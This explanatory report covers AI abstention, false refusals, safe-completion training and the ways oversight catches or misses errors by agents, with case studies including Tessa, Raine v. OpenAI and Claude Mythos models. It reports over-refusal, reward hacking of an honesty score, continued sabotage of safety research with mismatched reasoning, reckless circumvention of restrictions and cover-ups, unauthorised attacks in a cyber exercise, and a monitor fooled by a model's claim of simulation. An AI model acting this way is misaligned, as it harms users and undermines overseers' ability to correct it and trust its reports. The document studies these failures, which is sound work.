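| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Among unpaid participants, wrong answers more than doubled. Some replaced an "I don't know", but others replaced answers that people would have got right on their own. Payment made people ask the AI less often and decline to answer more often, but those with AI still declined far less than those without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of "I don't know" answers among unpaid participants fell from 35% to 1%.

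The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. They also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether it would be as steep with an AI that is usually right. If it were, most of the extra answers would be correct, and people would be justified in giving them.

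None of the experiments included an AI that said "I don't know", so they don't show how much a model's abstention protects its users. If people declined to answer as often after an AI abstained as they do without AI, a model that guesses would remove two safeguards, its own abstention and the user's. But people might instead feel freer to guess when the AI abstains.

### When a guess is better than no answer

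Abstaining too often can also cause harm. Someone who gets no answer about a drug interaction, for example, may take both drugs anyway. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B declined 56%. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated unsupported answers in a 50-question test, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

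Scoring rules can also reward too much caution. On the original AA-Omniscience, a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. But even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

But a more cautious model doesn't always give many fewer right answers. On KGHaluBench, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Gemma answered 59% incorrectly and Llama only 30%, because Llama abstained far more often.

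Users plausibly prefer answers, and Zhou and colleagues note that training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. But as with flattery, users' preference is weak evidence about what serves them, because they often can't tell a good answer from a bad guess when they rate it. Developers might also object on commercial grounds that a model that abstains can't protect people who abandon it for one that guesses, and this objection is harder to dismiss.

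How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm its wrong answers do and how often users catch them, much as the right braking threshold for Uber's car depended on its operator. Suppose an uncaught wrong answer does *H* times as much harm as a right answer does good, a caught one does no harm, and the user catches a share *c* of wrong answers. The penalty for a wrong answer should then be (1 − *c*)*H* times the reward for a right one. If *H* is 100 and the user catches 99% of errors, the penalty is 1, and the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the user catches only half of them, the penalty is 50, and the model should answer only when it is more than about 98% sure.

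A guess at an anagram is welcome because anyone can check it in seconds, but a guess at a drug dose usually isn't. Rather than just answering or refusing, a model can also say how sure it is or tell the user where to find a reliable answer, which *KGHaluBench* calls "constructive abstention". Tests that sort every response into right, wrong or abstained give no extra credit for either.

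## Chatbots that refuse less

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, such as for help making a bomb. This training can also make them decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, a mistake called *false refusal* or *over-refusal*. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for the problem, found that one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only dangerous requests, so developers also count false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. Reducing them makes a chatbot more useful, but may also make it answer more of the requests it should decline.

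### Two ways to refuse less

Suppose a chatbot estimates how likely each request is to be harmful and refuses if the estimate is above some threshold. It can refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. As with the braking of Uber's cars, a developer can move the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other, or make the chatbot better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which can reduce both.

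This made-up example shows what can happen when a developer raises the threshold. Of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 49,950 (5%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| Harmful requests answered | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| All errors | 50,050 | 10,190 |

The chatbot now handles 99% of requests correctly instead of 95%, but it gives twice as many harmful answers. The change avoids 39,960 false refusals and adds 100 harmful answers, so it does more harm than good if a harmful answer is more than about 400 times as bad as a false refusal. Help with a bomb is easily that bad, but a tasteless joke probably isn't.

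Which threshold looks better also depends on the mix of requests in the test. If half the requests were harmful, the same two thresholds would give error rates of 7.5% and 10.5%, and the new threshold would look worse. Neither mix is wrong, but a single error rate hides the trade-off, so developers need to report the error rates on harmful and harmless requests separately.

Users are also a poor safeguard. A radiologist may notice an AI's mistake, but someone who wants help with a crime has no reason to stop a chatbot from giving it. Without a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter on its answers, the catch rate is close to zero.

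### What the tests found

*XSTest* attributed false refusals mainly to models' oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, and by 2024 Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had an AI model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. They then used votes from three more models to decide which of the results were really harmless.

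The test has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues ran it on 32 models. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts (hard subset) | Answered harmful prompts |
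|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest case of a model that refused less and became less safe. Between March 2023 and January 2024, its refusals of harmless prompts fell by more than three-quarters, while its harmful answers rose sevenfold. The first two versions answered none of the harmful prompts about self-harm, and the third answered 12% of them. Google's Gemini came to refuse far more prompts, both harmless and harmful.

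But GPT-4 Turbo refused no more harmless prompts than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and answered less than a tenth as many harmful ones. It was one of the three models that had voted on which prompts were harmless, which may have improved its results, but an earlier GPT-4 version that hadn't voted did almost as well, refusing 12.1% of harmless prompts and answering 7.0% of harmful ones. So the correlation describes what developers had mostly achieved by 2024, and a better model could refuse fewer harmless prompts without answering more harmful ones.

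A correlation across models also can't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. Cui and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts but 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and about 10% more of the harmless ones. The increase in refusals of harmless prompts therefore varies a lot from model to model.

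Some of the "harmless" prompts may have been harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful, which would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. They chose the hard subset from prompts that models refused, so it may contain many of these mistakes. If it does, some refusals counted as false in the table would be correct, and the correlation would be too high.

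### Tessa

A chatbot limited to prewritten replies can't answer anything its developers didn't plan for, so in effect it refuses most requests. Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, started out roughly like this. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, by Tessa's developers, describes how they wrote conversations by hand and refined them. The programme that Tessa delivered had reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*.

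In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. The following spring, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced that it was closing its helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and got advice on losing weight, including a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

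Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the two organisations disagree about who approved the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said NEDA was never told about it and would not have agreed.

Generated answers probably caused the advice Maxwell received, but scripted answers weren't reliably safe either. In October 2022, another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy. Rauws said this text was scripted, while a leader of the original team denied having written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based. It cites an exchange in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great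 qualities!"

Nobody seems to have measured Tessa's refusal rate before or after the upgrade, and Maxwell was testing it rather than seeking help. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm the upgrade did. But it shows that a good trial result can stop applying once the system changes. Researchers had tested prewritten replies, and Cass then added a feature that could produce replies no expert on eating disorders had approved. NEDA was also about to close the helpline, which would make Tessa more important, although Thompson later said that these were separate decisions.

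### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that the company had weakened its rules on self-harm two months before his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The rules come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

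Gizmodo reports that the complaint points to rule changes in May 2024 and February 2025. The family says ChatGPT would have declined to discuss self-harm under the earlier rules. The later rules treated it as a "risky" topic requiring "care". The family argues that this turned a system based on refusal into one that tried to comfort Raine and keep him talking. TIME adds that the February version introduced a list of disallowed content that omitted self-harm, but kept another instruction on the subject elsewhere in the document. The omission therefore did not amount to permission for the model to encourage self-harm.

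OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It declined to comment on the details of the amended complaint but said it continually refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. After the original suit, it had promised stronger safeguards for long conversations and better responses to users in crisis.

*OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge joined Raine's case with about a dozen others in early 2026 and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more suits with other lawyers in October and expected them to join these cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that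 month, partly over suicide and self-harm. No ruling on whether the Raine family's allegations are true had yet been reported.

Even if the family is right about the rules, a change in the rules doesn't show how the model's behavior changed, and OpenAI has published no figures for how often ChatGPT refused such conversations before and after each change. Raine was also using GPT-4o, which was prone to sycophancy (see "The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew"), so the rules may not have been the only problem.

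Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages in Raine's conversations as self-harm content, and that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. If so, better detection alone would not have been enough. Safety depended on how the chatbot responded and whether anything outside it intervened.

### Safe answers instead of refusals

Refusals can do harm as well. One *OR-Bench* prompt is a question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, which a worried parent might well ask. Llama 3 8B refused 90% of the harmless prompts about self-harm in the benchmark's hard subset. A person in distress who gets a flat refusal may not ask anyone else. These tests count refusals but don't measure what happens to the people who receive them, so the size of this harm is unknown.

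OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that judges the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The old method trained the model to answer in full if a request seemed acceptable and to refuse if it didn't. The model could therefore answer one request and refuse another for the same information because the second sounded more suspicious. The old method worked especially badly for *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Many biology questions are of this kind.

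A *safe completion* gives as much help as the safety rules allow. That might be a general explanation without dangerous details, or a refusal with reasons and safer alternatives. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here are made-up scores for four possible answers to a dual-use question.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
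|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Training strongly rewards the model for offering something better than a bare refusal and does not reward it for giving dangerous detail. But the last row shows that a helpful enough answer with a minor violation can receive a higher reward than a completely safe one. The method therefore depends on how harshly the grader scores small violations.

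Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use to compare two small models that differed only in their safety training. The model given safe-completion training answered dual-use prompts more safely than the other model, and was about as safe overall on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about crime and other wrongdoing, although the extra failures were probably mild. It was also a little more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, where it explained the risks or suggested something safer, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

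They also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, with o3, an older model trained to refuse. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The models differ in many other ways, so the smaller comparison is better evidence about the method.

The remaining failures also became less severe. On a set of 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A test that only counts refusals would not detect this improvement.

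These are OpenAI's own results, and an AI did most of the grading. But Yuan and colleagues also asked people outside the company to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing, without showing them OpenAI's rules. In the controlled comparison, these reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. Reviewers without specialist knowledge may miss dangerous technical details, so their judgement is most useful as a check that the AI grader's scores didn't simply reflect OpenAI's preferences.

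*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method based on the same idea. It keeps a model's refusals of unsafe requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Claude Mythos Preview's refusals

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, also suggests that a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming easier to misuse. In tests where people or programs tried to get harmful help from it, they succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no rise in false refusals. (Anthropic still judged the model riskier in another respect; see "Claude Mythos Preview: better conduct in tests, higher assessed risk".)

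The detailed results are more mixed. The rates of harmful answers below are what remains after subtracting Anthropic's rates of harmless responses from 100%.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, standard test | 0.71% | 0.06% |
| Harmful answers, standard test | 0.73% | 2.16% |
| Harmless requests refused, harder test | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Harmful answers, harder test | 0.81% | 0.86% |
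| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 64% | 94% |

On the standard test, false refusals fell by more than 90% while harmful answers tripled, which resembles GPT-3.5 Turbo's trade-off on a much smaller scale. Anthropic attributes almost all of the increase in harmful answers to questions about illegal and controlled drugs, a category it had just added. The new model handled more than 25% of those questions badly, compared with less than 5% for the old one. The two models gave harmful answers about equally often on the harder test, which has no such questions.

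For suicide and self-harm, by contrast, the model refused fewer harmless questions and did much better in long conversations, a statistically significant improvement. But its refusal rate on political questions rose from 4.0% to 13.5%. A single false-refusal rate can therefore hide opposite changes on different subjects.

### When a lower refusal rate is a warning

A fall in false refusals is a warning sign if the same version also answers more harmful requests, or if the developer doesn't say whether it does. It is much less worrying if harmful answers are no more frequent or severe than before in each subject where they could do serious damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly failed this standard. GPT-5 meets it fairly well on OpenAI's evidence, and Mythos Preview meets it for self-harm but not for drugs.

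The test must also be large enough to detect a rise in harmful answers. With 600 harmful prompts, as in *OR-Bench*, an increase from 10% to 20% means 60 more harmful answers, which is hard to miss. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% means less than one more on average, so the test would probably not detect it, although harm in real use could have doubled. For dangers as rare and severe as help with a biological weapon, developers may need a separate, much larger set of prompts.

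Refusal rates in everyday use are harder to interpret than rates on a fixed set of prompts. They can fall without any change to the model because users have stopped asking questions they expect the chatbot to decline. After an update, users may also find that the chatbot will now discuss sensitive subjects, and ask about them more often. If requests of both kinds rose by half in the made-up example, the more permissive chatbot would give 300 harmful answers instead of 200, even though neither error rate had changed.

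## Claude Mythos Preview: better conduct in tests, higher assessed risk

Claude Mythos Preview does much of its work as an *agent*, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. An agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files or publishing confidential ones, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does damage only if someone acts on it. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model "by a significant margin", meaning that it acts as people intend more reliably than the company's other models. Anthropic also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

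Claude Mythos Preview can behave better in tests and still pose more risk, and the reasoning that connects these two judgements is sound. But the published evidence doesn't establish that it did more harm than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The more serious incidents later in 2026 involved a model that behaved badly, not just one with more opportunities to do damage.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. Such a guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs and follow into more dangerous places, so they may face more danger overall. Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model could be riskier in the same way, and they fit the four-factor accounting of expected harm:

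- When a more capable model does something harmful, it can do more damage, so severity rises.
- It often chooses methods that an ordinary user would find hard to follow. Someone who only glances at its work is less likely to notice a problem, so the catch rate falls.
- People can usefully give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, which gives them a reason to watch it less closely. This also lowers the catch rate, and it shifts exposure towards tasks in which mistakes cost more.

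Several fairly small changes of this kind can together outweigh an improvement in a model's conduct. Suppose a new model takes harmful actions half as often as the old one, but people use it 50% more, the share of harmful actions that nobody stops rises from 20% to 28%, and each unstopped action does 50% more damage. Total harm then rises by about 58% (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 1.575), although no single increase would have cancelled the improvement.

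There is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do more damage than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later test that was based on the same flaws but left out some of the browser's protections. Anthropic limited the model's exposure by restricting access to it, mainly because of these abilities.

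On the same climb, though, the experienced guide is still the safer choice. Likewise, a company that would give either model the same work, tools and supervision should expect fewer harmful actions from the better-behaved one. The comparison is a warning to companies that plan to supervise the new model less or give it riskier work.

### Results of the tests

In Anthropic's main test of conduct, an AI investigator tried to provoke bad behaviour from each model in about 2,300 sessions, and another AI scored the results. Mythos Preview showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour as Opus 4.6. In another test, Mythos Preview was partway through a difficult job on a simulated live system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. It took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases, the lowest rate of any Claude model in the comparison.

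Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each continue. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test in which outside testers gave models records of work where an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did so, its written reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, so a person checking the reasoning would have been less likely to notice the sabotage. The testers never saw the model start such sabotage unprompted, and it's unclear whether it would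 ever meet this situation in real use.

The conduct scores may also be too favourable. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set, found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic hadn't measured this for older models, so the comparison with Opus 4.6 could be biased in either direction.

Training on conduct scores can itself go wrong. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February, during the training of Mythos Preview, the model learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, so the reward no longer measured honesty. Anthropic noticed because its staff were also reading what the model wrote. The company then went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks.

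### One day of testing and a few dozen incidents

With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. With Claude Mythos Preview, the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours of extra testing. A team ran about a dozen checks, which included replaying a week of real requests from staff. They also tried to get the model to steal its own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it refused. They found no evidence that it was pursuing goals of its own, and internal use began on 24 February.

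Anthropic then observed "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use. In most of them, the model took reckless steps to finish a task, such as getting around restrictions, exposing internal material or disrupting other people's work. In rare cases it also seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned work, not pursuing a hidden goal.

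The 24-hour test had missed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic's automated tests were poor at imitating very long sessions on networked computers, where the problems arose. Restricting the model to a small group of testers limited both the danger and the variety of work they could try. Because the deadline was short, the testers had more reason to look for blatant failures.

Short tests are also likely to miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt. Clear cover-ups turned up in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so testers would need at least about 3 million sessions for the same chance of seeing one. Internal use was in effect a much larger test, but failures there had real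 consequences.

### How well the incidents support the claim

Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic then adjusted the training, and it reports no comparably severe misconduct by the final version. The incidents are therefore only indirect evidence about the final version, which Anthropic called its best-aligned model.

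They could still support the guide comparison if the earlier versions also behaved better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic states that they did, in every assessment that isolates a model's conduct from its abilities. But elsewhere in the system card, it attributes the rise in incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to "incrementally worse behavior" in earlier versions. The two statements are consistent if this means worse than the final version, but if it means worse than Opus 4.6, some of the rise was an ordinary alignment failure that the tests hadn't detected.

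Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents with Opus 4.6 or how much its staff used either model, so outsiders can't tell whether incidents became more common per hour of work or only in total. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, adds that monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6. Some of the rise may therefore come from incidents the company would previously have missed.

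A few dozen incidents are also too few to show how severe the next one might be. Suppose there were 36, none catastrophic, and each had the same independent chance of being catastrophic. That chance could still be as high as 8% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Expected harm depends heavily on that chance, and narrowing it down would require many more incidents or a good understanding of their causes.

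Even if risk did rise, better conduct was probably not the main cause, because the model also became more capable. Its capability makes its failures more damaging and its methods harder to follow, and an equally capable model that behaved worse would be more dangerous. Better conduct could add to the risk only by making people comfortable with giving the model more freedom. Anthropic reports that something like this happened. Its staff found the model unusually reliable and well aligned, and "accordingly" used it more broadly, often with more powerful tools and less human involvement. But they also had reason to do so because the model was good at the work, and Anthropic's account doesn't separate the two motives.

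### What the risk rating covers

The *Alignment Risk Update* rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers the danger that a model working inside a powerful organisation will, without being told to, take actions that make a later disaster more likely, such as distorting the results of safety research. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It also covers only Anthropic's own use of the model, because few outsiders had access.

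To reach the rating, Anthropic assessed how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better conduct makes an attempt less likely, while greater skill makes it more likely to succeed. If Mythos Preview were half as likely as Opus 4.6 to make an attempt, but its attempts were three times as likely to succeed, the risk per opportunity would be 50% higher.

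Anthropic gave no such numbers. The rating is its staff's judgement after weighing tests, training records, security measures and experience with older models. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low but not negligible". The two labels aren't directly comparable because the February assessment included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's explicit statement that risk had risen is more informative than either label, and it is fairly credible because a developer has an obvious interest in reporting the opposite.

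The company also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but thought more capable models would require greater rigour.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic reports that on the code-hosting site GitHub, the share of projects showing signs of a coding agent's work more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Wider use increases exposure to agents' errors, and if people watch agents less closely as they get used to them, they will also miss a larger share of those errors.

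Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before Mythos Preview existed. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

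Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption can also come too late, although Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for other companies' software were irreversible.

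These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, not better and worse models. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Two other results are more relevant to what happens as agents improve:

- Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Claude Code on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. This resembles effort crowding-out, but they may simply have had fewer errors to correct.
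- The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that people were also giving existing models more freedom.

Difficult work also seems to get the least supervision. In the data from other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

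Independent data on Claude Code in *SWE-chat* (2026) also show that users remain active. They interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time, and objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. They did this even when the agent wrote all the code, yet those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due entirely to the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring an agent more demanding agreed more strongly that they had approved code they didn't fully understand.

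Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct measurement of a catch rate. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming exercise and replaced the command in one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

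The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in ordinary use people approve 97% of such requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

If the experiment is a fair guide, requests for permission were a poor safeguard, so giving them up loses little protection. People let 86.4% of dangerous commands through, so ending all checks could raise the number that get through by at most 16%. Auto mode lets through only 11%, so an agent using it would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than with human approval.

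More autonomy therefore doesn't have to lower the catch rate, as long as an effective safeguard replaces the person. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

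### Mythos 5 and later incidents

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs (21%) by Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The other models took such action in 1 of their 79 runs.

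AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted, though in the most severe case Mythos 5 had tried to compromise a real software project. The test differed from ordinary use because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off.

Greater capability may account for part of the difference, since a weaker model might give up before finding a way to attack anyone. But the follow-up investigation also found worse conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

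A separate investigation by Anthropic covered four other incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misconduct this severe. Mythos 5 was reckless, unlike the guide in Anthropic's comparison, who is careful but takes on harder climbs.

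The same investigation supports Anthropic's concern that capable models are harder to oversee. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic also believes that none of these four incidents would have occurred if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended. A model less capable than Mythos 5 caused one of them in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

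Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's recreated exercise, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic's simulations leave the same doubt, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

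In August, before these investigations were complete, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company also had less confidence in its assessment of a new internal model, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure gains in capability. The incidents revealed misconduct that earlier tests had missed, so the April rating may have been too low, and the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that risk had risen since then.

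## How to measure the risk of the deployed system

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview by judgement and published no figures for how often people missed the model's harmful actions. Developers can measure such rates. If they know how an update changes the share of harmful actions that people catch, they can use the accounting from "How a better score can go with more harm" to estimate whether the new version will do more harm than the one it replaces.

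### The release test

To find how an update changes expected harm, divide the new value of each of the four factors by its old value and multiply the results:

change in harm = change in use × change in error rate × change in uncaught share × change in severity

Expected harm rises if the product is above 1. An update that halves the error rate therefore raises expected harm if the product of the other three factors more than doubles.

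Developers usually know the model's error rate and can forecast how much the system will be used, but they seldom know what share of the errors people fail to catch. They can measure this by planting errors in people's ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Airport security routinely does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

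Suppose an insurer's staff review claim decisions drafted by an AI. Researchers plant 200 errors from the AI's old version in the drafts that one group reviews, and 200 from the new version in the drafts that a similar group reviews. The figures are made up.

| | Old version | New version | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 180 of 200 | 150 of 200 | |
| Share not caught | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
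| Rate of harmful errors | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Uses per year | 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 |
| Harmful errors not caught per year | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |

If severity stays the same, expected harm rises by 50% (0.5 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 1.5), even though the new version makes half as many errors per use.

It helps to work out what would change this conclusion. Harm would stay about level if reviewers caught 167 of the new version's errors instead of 150, if the error rate fell by two-thirds instead of half, or if each uncaught error did a third less damage. If use stayed at its old level, harm would still rise by 25%. The insurer's cheapest remedy may be to keep the new version and add a second reviewer for the largest claims.

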